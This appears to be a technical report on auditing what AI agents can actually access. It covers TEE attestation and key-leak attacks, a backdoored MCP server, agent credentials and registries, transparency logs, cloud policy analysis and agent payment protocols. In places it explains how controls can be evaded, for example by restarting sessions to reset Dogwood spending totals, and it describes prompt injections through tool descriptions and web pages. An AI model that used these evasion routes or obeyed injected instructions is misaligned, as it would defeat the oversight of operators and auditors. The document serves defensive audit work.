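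Tools on other machines also run outside the agent's TEE, so the attestation report does not cover their code. It also does not cover the instructions the agent reads. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a TEE will correctly run an agent even after an attacker has used a malicious document to replace the agent's goals.

Measuring the gateway would be more useful, provided the agent can reach outside systems only through it. If the list of permitted tools is part of the gateway's code, adding a tool changes the measurement. If the list is in a separate file, the gateway can include the file's hash in each signed report. In either case, the auditor would have hardware-backed evidence of both the list and the program that enforces it.

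An attestation report describes only one program on one machine. A deceptive operator could show the auditor an attested gateway and send real payments through another one. The bank could prevent this by giving its credential only to software that passes the attestation check.

### When attestation keys leak

Hardware attestation depends on the attestation key staying inside the processor. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that can extract such keys: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine. The first two worked only on systems with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, while TEE.fail affects current Intel and AMD servers.

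In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted keys from machines that counted as fully trusted and up to date. With those keys, they could sign reports for programs that had no TEE protection. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation check for AI processors while running the work elsewhere, unprotected. An operator that did this could send an auditor a valid report about an approved gateway while running a different one.

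Each processor has its own key, so a thief who steals one key can impersonate only one processor. But Keysight (2025) points out that a verifier can't tell whether a report came from the processor or from someone who stole its key. A thief with a single key can therefore run the software anywhere and still fool a verifier that accepts reports from any genuine processor.

Intel confirmed that WireTap and Battering RAM can expose attestation keys, but said that such attacks were outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia also acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity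 Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

Schneier objects that physical access is the threat these enclaves are supposed to protect against. The chipmakers can answer that they always meant their server products for data centres with guards and locked doors. Chuang and colleagues found that many services use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine, even though the chipmakers rely on that same party for physical security. For an auditor, Schneier's objection is decisive if the machine is in the operator's own building, because the party being audited then has physical access to it.

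Attestation is still useful if someone other than the agent's operator holds the machine. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation report to find out how the platform is physically protected, and says that platform owners can show which machines are theirs. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or to accept only processors on an approved list. An auditor could likewise accept reports only from listed machines at an independent cloud provider. A deceptive operator would then need physical access to one of those machines or an accomplice at the provider.

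The auditor will probably need this precaution for years. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the underlying weakness in existing processors with an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Fifteen clean releases of postmark-mcp

Code can be malicious even when its attestation is genuine. In September 2025, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, says it had nothing to do with the package, and that the impersonator built trust over 15 versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. The backdoor, which the security firm Koi discovered and describes as a single line of code, sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

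If an operator had reviewed version 1.0.15 and pinned it (fixed the exact version, ideally by its hash), the operator's agent would have kept running the clean code. Any attempt to load 1.0.16 would have failed the check because the hashes would have differed.

Acharya and Gupta's record might well have missed the change. The version number went up, so the rollback check would pass. A line that adds a hidden recipient requires no new wording, arguments or dependencies, so the two hashes could stay the same.

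Pinning would not have protected an operator that first installed version 1.0.16, because the approved hash would be that of the malicious code and every later comparison would match. Pinning would even keep the backdoor in place after other people knew about it. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, published an entry on the package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, and npm removed the package, but removal doesn't delete installed copies. An operator that pins its tools therefore also has to check the approved versions against such databases.

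The package's history of clean releases was weaker evidence than it looked. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* says the package first appeared on 15 September and the malicious version followed on 17 September, so all the clean releases may have come out within two days. Another report puts the period at several months. ThaiCERT counts more than 1,643 downloads of the package before its removal.

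If the September dates are right, the OSV entry appeared nine days after the malicious release, so an operator that waited two weeks and checked OSV before accepting any new version would have avoided it. An operator that required Postmark's own signature would have rejected the package even earlier, at version 1.0.0, because Postmark had not published an MCP server on npm.

### The invoice agent's changed payment tool

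Suppose the invoice company approved its payment tool on 1 March, and on 12 March the supplier changed the tool's code to accept new payees. Where the tool runs determines what the company would notice.

| Where the tool runs | What the company can attest | What happens after 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's machine, from source code | The code | The hash no longer matches, and the verifier refuses the next payment |
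| On the supplier's server | The description | Nothing, as long as the payee goes into the same argument as before |
| On the supplier's server, inside a TEE | The code that the processor measured | The measurement differs from the reference value as soon as someone requests a new report |

If the verifier refuses a payment, unpaid bills will soon put the company under pressure to approve the new version. A careful reviewer would compare the two versions and find that the new one no longer checks payees, but a careless reviewer might sign a new certificate within the hour. The hash would then match a tool that breaks the company's declaration. The auditor should therefore ask for the code behind every certificate that was valid in March and read what changed between versions.

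The auditor can also use the certificates' dates to tell which payments went through the old code and which through the new. If the company issued a new certificate on 12 March, the auditor can check the bank's record for unfamiliar payees from that day on.

An honest company whose supplier runs the tool without a TEE has fewer options. It can ask the supplier for signed hashes of each release, though it would have to trust the supplier to run the code it signed. It can also ask the bank to restrict the credential to approved payees, so that the supplier's change would not affect who gets paid.

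## Registries of agents, credentials and grants

Even if the company attested every program its agent loads, an auditor wouldn't know which credentials the agent holds, though whoever issued them may have a record. Companies keep several different kinds of these records and tend to call them all registries.

| Registry | Typical entry | What it shows about access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory | "Invoice agent, owned by the finance department" | Nothing, unless someone typed in the permissions |
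| Approved-tool list | "Payment tool, version 3, approved on 1 March" | What the agent is supposed to use |
| Grant record | "Token for the invoice agent, read invoices, 10:02 to 11:02" | What one authorization server has allowed the agent to do |

An auditor needs the agent inventory to find out who is responsible for an agent and to choose agents to examine. Any permissions column in it only repeats the operator's declaration. The approved-tool list is a policy, and an agent can run tools that aren't on it. Only the grant record is direct evidence of the permissions an agent holds, because the authorization server writes each entry as it issues the permission.

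The grant record covers only credentials issued by the company's authorization server. The bank and the storage provider issue their own, and an employee can create a static API key on a provider's settings page without involving that server. Such keys are common. IAMDevBox, a blog, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard framework for issuing access tokens.

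Large vendors now offer agent inventories as products. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in May 2025, puts agents in the same directory as employees. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore has a directory of agent identities and a vault for their tokens. If one vendor runs both the directory and the authorization server, an auditor can look up an agent and its grants together. The auditor would still miss keys issued by other providers and unregistered agents.

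### AIMS: one identity per agent

AIMS, whose audit-log fields were discussed earlier, would bring more credentials into grant records. In the AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, a running program that has to prove its identity to other programs. They explain how to combine existing protocols and define no new ones. Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft, argues in *Assembly Required* that the industry already has the standards and lacks only a plan for assembling them.

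Under AIMS, each agent has exactly one identifier, which is unique within its organisation's systems and stays the same for as long as the identity exists. A credential ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. The draft calls static API keys an antipattern, because such a key works for anyone who holds it, doesn't identify the holder, usually lasts a long time and is hard to replace. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. The invoice agent breaks that rule, since its model can open a shell and print the environment variables that contain them.

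The credential proves which agent is calling. To use a resource, the agent also needs an OAuth access token, which it can get in two ways:

- A user approves the access. An employee signs in to the authorization server, sees what the agent is asking for and agrees. The server sends the agent a code, and the agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for a token. The token names both the agent and the employee.
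- The agent obtains access for itself. It proves its identity and requests a token, and the server decides by applying its policy. No employee has to approve the request.

If an employee approved a grant, the auditor can ask whether that employee had the authority to approve it. If the agent obtained the grant itself, there may be no approval to check, so the auditor has to examine the policy that allowed it and find out who wrote that policy.

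Grants can also involve more than one organisation. When a resource belongs to another company, the agent can exchange its token for a signed grant and present that to the other company's authorization server, which issues its own token. The auditor then needs both servers' records. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing token systems handle such delegation poorly because they were designed for a single organisation and a few steps of delegation.

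By 9 September 2026, the IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced the July version with a working-group draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but it can still change and nobody has to follow it.

The draft had supporters and critics before then. According to the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), held in June, Yaron Sheffer wanted the group to adopt it but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". At an IETF meeting in July, another participant doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret would count as one. The answer matters to auditors because access is hardest to trace when an agent logs in with a fixed secret.

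Parts of the scheme are already in use. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let programs sign in with workload identities instead of static keys.

### Why agents end up sharing credentials

Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, explains why companies let agents share credentials even when they know they shouldn't. Agent platforms let staff create an agent for each chat channel, code repository or pipeline. The person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services it will use, so all the agents share one credential. Participants at the July IETF meeting heard about a similar problem with sub-agents, which often use the credentials of the agent that started them.

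Carleton, who works at Anthropic but isn't presenting a company position, suggests that the platform vouch for its agents. An administrator configures the authorization server once to trust the platform. The platform then signs a short statement for each agent, giving a permanent identifier and properties such as groups and roles. The authorization server must accept any agent with a valid statement, even on first contact, and the resource owner decides what each property allows.

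This would let a service tell agents apart, but an auditor would have to collect more records. Nobody outside the platform would need to keep a list of agents, since copying them into the company's directory is optional. The grant record might also show only that an agent was a "responder". If the resource owner later allowed responders to delete files, every agent with that role would gain the right without a new grant. The auditor would therefore need the history of each role's permissions as well as the record of tokens.

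### When a server ignores who is calling

A resource may be unable to identify the agent behind a request, even if the agent has a proper identity. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* describes a weakness called caller identity confusion, in which an MCP server obtains authorization while serving one caller and then uses it for others. In the study, some servers made no authorization checks, many checked once and stored the result for every caller, and a smaller number checked each caller.

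MCPAuthChecker is a program built to measure how common the weakness is. It traces the code from each tool call to any sensitive operation and searches for an authorization check along the way. If there is a check but the code doesn't show whether it applies to every call, the program calls the tool to test whether the call succeeds. Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, stored or reused authorization. The share was 52% among servers meant for developers.

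Not all of these code weaknesses will be exploitable. An attacker would have to send requests to a server that a legitimate user had already authorized, so a server that only one agent can reach is in much less danger. The researchers also examined 87 popular MCP projects and found 8 with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

For an audit, though, the weakness matters even without an attacker. Suppose the invoice agent has used the payment server, and the second agent then sends that server a payment request. If the server doesn't check which agent is calling, it will use the same bank credential it used for the invoice agent. The second agent could then pay someone even if the inventory lists both agents accurately and the grant record correctly shows that the second agent has no payment grant.

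### Signed receipts and permits

The operator may run the authorization server and could change its records. Some proposals therefore add signed evidence of what someone authorized.

In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) proposes that the user sign a receipt before the agent starts work. The receipt lists the permitted and forbidden operations, the period it covers and a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. It can also include a hash of the available tools' definitions. The receipt goes into an append-only log, and the agent may not act until the log returns a confirmation. Before every action, a program checks the receipt again, including whether the user has revoked it and whether the operator's instructions still match the hash.

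In the invoice case, the main benefit would be to stop the company from changing D retroactively. It couldn't claim in April that its March declaration had included the shell. A receipt is much weaker evidence about R, since the storage provider would accept the administrator's key without one. Nelson also acknowledges that a compromised runtime could request the check, get permission and then ignore the limits. The proposed remedy is to run the agent in a TEE and have the operating system block anything outside the receipt.

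The protocol's stated aim became more modest between versions. In April, Nelson wrote that it "removes the operator as a trusted third party", while the June version says it reduces reliance on the operator. Even that benefit requires the user and the operator to be different parties, and in the invoice example they are the same company.

In *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026), a permit covers a single decision. Before a request is sent, the authorizing software signs a record of whether it allowed the request, along with a hash of the request's contents. Afterwards, it signs a second record containing a hash of what it sent. If the hashes differ, the request recorded as sent is not the one the software approved.

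In Munoz's own implementation, however, the software copies the second hash from the first, so a match doesn't prove what was sent. A separate check compares the two requests just before sending, but it doesn't produce its own signed record. An auditor who receives matching hashes should ask how the software computed the second one.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes adding permits to AIMS, which doesn't define a signed record of the authorization decision. Another draft submitted to the IETF proposes a receipt for confirming offline that an authorized person approved one specific action. Both kinds of record cover single actions, so, like logs, they would not show that the invoice agent holds a storage key it has never used.

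### How a transparency log works

Nelson and Munoz both rely on append-only logs. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its designers wanted to prevent attacks like the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, in which intruders created a false certificate for Google. Before these logs existed, a site's owner had no reliable way to learn that someone had issued a certificate in the site's name.

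A Certificate Transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. We can combine two hashes with the same simple arithmetic as in the hash-chain example, multiplying the first by 7, adding the second and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose a log contains four grants with hashes 23, 40, 58 and 15.

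| Combine | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grants 1 and 2 | 7 × 23 + 40 = 201 | 7 |
| Grants 3 and 4 | 7 × 58 + 15 = 421 | 33 |
| The two results | 7 × 7 + 33 = 82 | 82 (the root) |

The log's operator signs the root, 82, and publishes it. Readers can then ask for two kinds of proof.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. For grant 3, the operator supplies 15 and 7. The reader combines 58 with 15 to get 33, then combines 7 with 33 to get 82, which matches the root. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing about 20 hashes for a million entries. With the hash chain that Munoz uses, the reader has to recompute every link between the entry and a signed checkpoint.

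A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. A reader who saved the root when the log held two grants has 7. The operator supplies 33, and the reader checks that 7 and 33 combine to give the current root, 82. With a real hash function, the operator could not feasibly find a number that worked after altering or removing either of the first two grants.

Neither proof shows that an entry is legitimate. Programs called monitors read every new entry and look for suspicious ones. A website's owner can watch for certificates in the site's name that the owner never requested. A company or regulator could likewise watch for new grants to the invoice agent. But such a monitor would miss the storage key, because the administrator did request it and no entry names the agent.

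A dishonest log operator can also keep two versions of the log, showing one to the auditor and the other to everyone else. Each version can pass its own inclusion and consistency checks, so readers discover the deception only if they compare roots or all require a signature from the same independent witness.

Munoz and Nelson both acknowledge this danger, and Munoz suggests having outside timestamping services sign the checkpoints. But an ordinary timestamping service signs any hash it receives, so an operator could get timestamps for both versions. A better witness would store the last root it signed and require a consistency proof before signing the next one.

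### Why registration depends on refusal

A transparency log can't force anyone to use it. Munoz says that such a log moves the problem of unrecorded actions elsewhere without solving it. Browsers enforce the use of Certificate Transparency logs. Since 2018, Chrome has required new public certificates to come with signed promises from log operators to record them, so Chrome users can't rely on a certificate whose issuer avoids the logs.

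An unregistered agent credential would be equally useless only if resource owners refused it, as some cloud and payment providers could. This is harder to arrange than it was for websites, where a few browser makers could change the rules for most of the web. Every bank, storage provider and software supplier controls access to its own resources. If a bank refuses unregistered credentials but a storage provider accepts them, the grant record can support claims about an agent's access to payments but not about its access to files.

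Public registration would run into the same difficulty. Under such a scheme, operators would have to enter their agents in a register that a government or industry body keeps. People could then look up who is responsible for an agent that has caused harm. There are three main objections:

- Cost. Companies that create an agent for every channel or pipeline would have a great many entries to keep up to date. Registering operators would be cheaper, but the register would then say little about individual agents.
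- Privacy. Munoz warns that readers could combine the identifiers in authorization records to work out who the users are. A detailed public entry for the invoice agent could also tell thieves which bank the company uses and which agent can make payments.
- Evasion. A deceptive operator could leave out an agent or describe its access falsely, while honest operators bore the cost of registering.

A public register that lists only a contact name and an agent identifier would avoid much of the first two problems. It would help trace responsibility, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it about what the agent can access.

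### Revocation takes time

A grant record may show that a company withdrew an agent's access at 10:00, but the agent may still have had access at 10:30. Some resources query the authorization server each time they receive a token, so they can reject it as soon as the server revokes it. Others verify the server's signature on the token themselves and, unless they are notified of the revocation, keep accepting the token until it expires.

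AIMS lets services subscribe to such notices and requires recipients to act on them "without undue delay", but sets no time limit. Lombardo mentions a newer proposal, WISE, that defines notices for workload lifecycle events, such as a change of credentials or a loss of trust.

Carleton's design relies on expiry instead. When a company retires an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. The statement in Carleton's example lasts five minutes. The draft doesn't set a lifetime for access tokens, but if they lasted an hour, a retired agent could keep its access for up to 65 minutes. Nelson's design can have a similar delay, because by default a program may rely on a stored revocation list that is up to an hour old. If it has no list that recent, it must refuse the action. A user can also mark a receipt as requiring a live check.

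An hour's delay may be acceptable for reading invoices, but it is long for payments. At one payment a minute, the invoice agent could send 60 payments, or up to 30,000 euros, without exceeding its per-payment limit. An auditor can measure the real delay by revoking a test grant and trying it every few seconds until the resource refuses. The operation should stay in R until the resource refuses it, whatever revocation time the grant record gives.

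Static keys are worse because many never expire. Deleting an agent from the inventory doesn't disable its key. If several programs share the key, staff have a good reason to put off replacing it, because each program will stop working until someone updates it.

### Looking for the invoice agent's storage key

The invoice company could keep all three registries accurate and up to date and still not find the administrator's key in them. The agent inventory and the approved-tool list don't cover keys, and the company's authorization server didn't issue this one. Only the storage provider lists it, under the administrator's name.

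The provider's list is still the best place to start. The auditor can ask the company to name every program that uses each static key on the list. If the company can't say who uses the administrator's key, or where the copies are, it can't support its claim about storage.

When the key is replaced and the provider disables the old one, the copy in the invoice agent's environment will become useless. The agent has never used that key, so it will keep working normally. But the company may have a system that automatically gives the same secrets to every program on the machine, in which case the new key would appear in the agent's environment when the agent restarts. To test for this, the auditor should restart the agent after the replacement and check its environment again.

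A more lasting solution is for the storage provider to refuse static keys for the company's account and accept only short-lived tokens from the company's authorization server. A copied key then no longer gives the agent access to storage, and the grant record covers every new token that gives access. But if the change took effect on 15 March, the agent had access to the company's files for the first two weeks of the month, and the claim for March as a whole is false.

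## Enforcement by cloud and payment providers

Once a storage provider refuses static keys, an auditor doesn't have to find every copy of them. Any limit that an outside company enforces simplifies an audit in a similar way. Suppose the invoice company's bank rejects every payment above 500 euros from a certain account. Then R, the agent's effective access, can't include such a payment, whether the request comes from the payment tool, the shell or the second agent. To establish this, the auditor needs to know what the bank would refuse, but doesn't need a record of what the agent did.

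A provider's refusal is better evidence than a log for the claim that an agent can do nothing beyond its declared permissions, because the refusal also covers requests that nobody has made yet. The operator also doesn't run the bank that enforces the agent's payment limits, but it usually chooses those limits, so the auditor has to find out who could have changed them during the audit period.

### Rules that an administrator's key can't change

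A cloud provider checks requests against identity policies, which set out what each user or program may do. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a request fails unless a rule allows it, and a rule that denies it overrides any that allow it. The invoice company could therefore add a rule that denies all access to its storage from outside the administrators' network. The key in the agent's environment would then stop working from the agent's machine but would still work for the administrator.

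The company has to write this rule carefully. If the rule denies only reading and writing files, the agent might be able to use the administrator's key to delete the rule and then open the files.

The rule is safer if it is set above the level of the account. Companies often divide their cloud use among many accounts that belong to one organisation. AWS lets the organisation set service control policies, which limit what anyone in a member account can do and which the account's own administrator can't remove. These policies don't apply to the management account, from which the company sets them, so the auditor should check that the agent can't reach that account's credentials.

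A company controls its own management account, so it could deceive an auditor by briefly lifting the cap. AWS's CloudTrail log, which the company doesn't write, would record who changed the setting and when. But AWS shows only the last 90 days of changes by default. Older entries survive only if the company stored copies, which it can usually delete. An auditor who will review March's activity in September should therefore arrange beforehand for someone outside the company to receive a copy of the log.

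CloudTrail also doesn't record reads of individual files unless the customer turns on logging for them. Without it, the auditor could see every change to the storage rules in March but not whether anyone used the administrator's key to open a file.

### Network exits and sandboxes

Identity policies protect one provider's resources, while outbound network rules limit which providers an agent can contact. Podala Narasimha describes such rules for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines. All outgoing connections from the agent are blocked by default, and the operator then allows connections to the hostname lookup service, the gateway and the model. The rule for the model uses its hostname because its IP addresses change.

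The large clouds differed in late 2026 in how much of this they supplied, according to Podala Narasimha:

| Cloud | Exit rules by hostname | Sandbox for code that the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The customer adds other software or a proxy | The customer installs one |
| Microsoft Azure | Paid add-on | Managed, with a small virtual machine for each workload |
| Google Cloud | Available with one of its network systems | Managed, with a substitute for the operating system's core |

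On AWS, the operator builds and updates part of the barrier, so an auditor has to inspect that software as well as the rules.

Data can still leak when an agent has only three exits. Anything the agent reads can reach the model's provider, a risk that Podala Narasimha accepts because the agent can't work without the model. The sample rules also let the agent look up any hostname, and a program can send data out inside the names it looks up. If a storage service uses one hostname for all its customers, a rule that allows access to the company's storage also allows access to other customers' storage. Google offers a control that limits where data can go even when the credentials are valid, which would help with a stray storage key.

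Tool servers need limits of their own, because many run on the operator's machine with all the rights of the account that started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs each MCP server in a container that restricts its access to files, secrets and the network. A manifest lists the capabilities the server needs, such as reading files. When the server starts, the user narrows these to particular folders and web addresses, and the container blocks everything else. If the manifest omits a capability the server needs, the server stops working properly, as an Android app would.

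Few existing servers have such manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, of whom 71 never replied, 4 were still discussing the manifest, and 21 gave an answer. They report that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this figure is based on only those 21 answers, 17 of which accepted the manifest.

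The researchers also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container stopped eight of the attacks and part of a ninth, and it slowed ordinary operations by less than a millisecond on average. One of the five attacks it missed used a tool description containing instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The container didn't block the transfers because they still went through a permitted service. The invoice agent's altered payment tool would also get past it, since the tool needs to contact the bank and the container can't check whether the recipient is an approved supplier.

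*AgentBound* installs the server's software before closing the network, so malicious code that runs during installation could still send data out. The operator also runs the container, so it would count as independent evidence only if a cloud provider or another outsider ran it instead.

### From an access policy to a formula

A policy may contain hundreds of rules, and their combined effect is hard to work out by reading them one at a time. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how software can check rules together when they are written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Cedar has no loops or stored state, so software can translate a policy into a logical formula and analyse every possible request at once.

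Suppose the invoice company means to let its agent pay if the payee is on the approved list *and* the amount is at most 500 euros, but someone types "or" instead of "and". Let A stand for "the payee is on the approved list" and B for "the amount is at most 500 euros". With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

- The policy allows a payment if A ∨ B.
- The declaration allows a payment if A ∧ B.
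- The policy is too broad if (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B) can be true.

A program called a solver looks for values that make the last formula true. It might give the auditor a payment of 40,000 euros to an approved supplier, which the policy allows (A is true) but the declaration forbids (B is false).

After the company corrects the rule, the last formula becomes (A ∧ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B), which is a contradiction, so no payee and amount can make it true. This proves that the policy allows no payment outside the declaration, including payments the auditor would never have thought to try. The same method works for larger policies. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does, so the solver combines all the rules into one formula.

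Harrison and colleagues showed that no general method can predict future grants, but that result doesn't apply here because the solver considers only the rules in force now. If the rules change, someone has to run it again. AWS offers an open-source tool that compares two versions of a policy and reports whether the new one is more permissive. In one example, an administrator loosens a policy by adding a second condition to an exception, although the change looks like a tightening. The exception now applies less often, so the policy allows an order for 73 limited-edition products that it used to block. An auditor could run this tool on every version of the policy that was in force in March without relying on AWS or the company for the answer.

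The proof covers only what the formula contains, and several things that matter to an audit are missing from it:

- **Who holds a key.** AWS applies similar reasoning to ordinary access policies in a service called IAM Access Analyzer. It might prove that only the administrator can read the payroll files. The agent could still read them, because the provider treats anyone who presents the administrator's key as the administrator.
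- **What the tool does.** The policy checks the payee in the agent's request. An altered payment tool could accept a request that names an approved supplier and pay someone else.
- **What is on the list.** Anyone who can add a supplier to the approved list can widen the agent's access without touching the policy.
- **Whether someone translated the declaration correctly.** AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which the text limits refunds to "$500 or less" but the rule requires less than 500, so the policy would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That slip is harmless. But if a person makes the same mistake in the policy and in the formula for the declaration, the solver will find no difference between them.

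### AWS's policy service for agents

AWS has built this analysis into a service for controlling agents, which became generally available in thirteen regions in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The customer attaches a set of policies to a gateway that AWS runs. The gateway blocks every tool call that the policies don't allow, and it omits tools that the policies would always block from the list it gives the agent. Customers can also write rules in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar. The analysis flags translated rules that allow or forbid everything.

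The gateway, which AWS calls "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", checks only the calls that go through it. The invoice agent can still use its shell without going through the gateway. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service also records each decision in the CloudWatch monitoring system. As with CloudTrail, AWS writes these records, but the customer decides how long to keep them.

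Cedar is simple, but it considers one request at a time, so it can't express limits on a sequence of actions (InfoQ, 2026). AWS has therefore added Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. For example, a Dogwood rule can require an approval within the previous hour or keep a running total of payments below a limit.

The running total is easy to evade. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the history covers one session, and that the caller chooses the session's identifier. Suppose the invoice company limits the agent to 2,000 euros per day. After four payments of 499 euros, the gateway refuses a fifth. But the total returns to zero whenever the agent's runtime starts a new session, so in ten sessions the agent could make forty payments worth 19,960 euros. AWS warns about this for limits on the number of calls, and running totals use the same history.

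The total also restarts when someone adds or updates a rule of this kind, because AWS then ends the active sessions. No rule can look back more than 24 hours, so these rules can't enforce a monthly budget. An auditor should also check that the policy is in enforcing mode, because in log-only mode AWS records what each rule would have decided but doesn't apply the decision.

Podala Narasimha instead describes an open-source gateway and policy engine that run unchanged on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, so an operator can use the same rules on all three. But the operator also runs the gateway, so an auditor who distrusts the operator can't rely on an outsider to enforce the rules.

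### Payment credentials for agents

An ordinary card number works at almost any shop up to the card's limit, which is far more access than most agents need. Payment companies have therefore designed narrower credentials.

Visa handles an agent's identity and its spending limits separately. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a merchant's website. The merchant's main task is to check the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. VentureBeat reports that merchants compare signatures with Visa's registry of approved agents. Each signature works only once, so a thief can't reuse it. A merchant can turn away an agent whose signature fails, but can't tell from a valid signature how much the agent may spend.

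To buy something through Visa, an AI agent sends it a purchase instruction. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires the instruction to include an expiry time and an amount above which the payment should be declined, but makes the merchant's name optional. The guide's sample instruction sets the amount at $10,000 and leaves the merchant's name blank, while a separate text field reads "Authorize payment to Best Buy". An auditor who read only that text field would think the payment could go only to Best Buy. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that users' preset limits go directly into Visa's payment network, so Visa itself can refuse a payment that exceeds them.

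Under its Agent Pay scheme, Mastercard tells merchants to test that they validate agents' signatures and that the payment credential matches its signed hash. Stripe puts limits into the credential itself, which it calls a shared payment token. Each token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time, and Stripe refuses charges outside those limits.

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs an open mandate, which sets limits and names the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate allows up to 200 dollars to one merchant and expires after an hour. The agent then signs a closed mandate for 199 dollars, which contains a hash of the merchant's signed order so that nobody can use it for a different order.

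Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, up to four parties can refuse the purchase. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against the limits before releasing the credential, and the card network may do the same. The merchant checks that the user authorised these items. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order. All of them must use conventional code for these checks, not a language model.

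| Credential | Payee | Amount | Time | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa agent signature | The merchant that receives it | No limit | Brief, and works once | Merchant |
| Visa purchase instruction | Optional | Maximum required | Expiry required | Visa |
| AP2 open payment mandate | Optional list | Optional maximum and budget | Short expiry recommended | Credential supplier or card network |
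| Stripe shared payment token | One seller | Maximum | Expiry | Stripe |

AP2 has weaknesses as evidence. One company may play every role, so the auditor has to ask who actually made each check. AP2 also forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, so preventing some double purchases depends on the agent's own software. A mandate for repeated payments can include a budget, but someone has to track the total spent, and two credential suppliers that each kept their own total could together approve twice the budget.

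The units in an amount limit could also cause errors. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets it at 100.50. A program that followed the definition would have to reject that value, while one that treated it as dollars would also read a correctly written limit of 50,000 cents ($500) as $50,000.

Researchers have found more serious problems with AP2. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 controls what an agent executes but not how it decides what to buy. Hidden instructions in a web page could therefore lead an agent to choose the wrong product and pay for it with a valid mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports that an earlier study of version 0.1 also found flaws that let someone reuse a mandate or attach it to another transaction undetected. Version 0.2 had received little study by August 2026.

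These schemes are still new. Visa's developer guide dates the pilot release to September 2025, and agents need Visa's approval before they can handle real payments. An auditor can't assume that a particular bank or merchant supports any of them.

### Supplier limits for the invoice agent

These schemes are mostly for shopping, but the invoice agent pays bills that the company already owes, so older controls on company cards suit it better. Visa's *Getting Started* describes rules that limit spending on a company card, including one that blocks online payments above a chosen amount. It also describes a service that lets the card's issuer restrict the card to validated suppliers.

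If the company sets that amount to 500 euros and restricts the card to its approved suppliers, the issuer will refuse larger payments and payments to anyone else, even though the payment tool no longer checks the payee. The issuer doesn't need to know that an agent sent the request. If the agent pays only by card, this solves the problem of the altered tool more simply than comparing hashes of its code. For bank transfers, the company would need similar limits from its bank.

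The auditor should get the history of these settings from the issuer, because the current limit does not show whether the limit was higher on an earlier day. The auditor should also confirm that nothing the agent can reach can change the settings.

The auditor can ask the provider to evaluate a request made with the storage key from the invoice agent's machine. If the organisation's rules deny the request, the agent can't use the key from there. But if the second agent's machine is on the administrators' network, the invoice agent might still get the files by sending the key to the second agent, so the company would have to apply the rule to that machine as well.

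### What a provider can't see

Infrastructure can prove a good deal about what an agent can do within one provider's domain, but not what it can do elsewhere. A company's bank, for example, doesn't know whether the company has an account at another bank, or whether the agent holds credentials for it.

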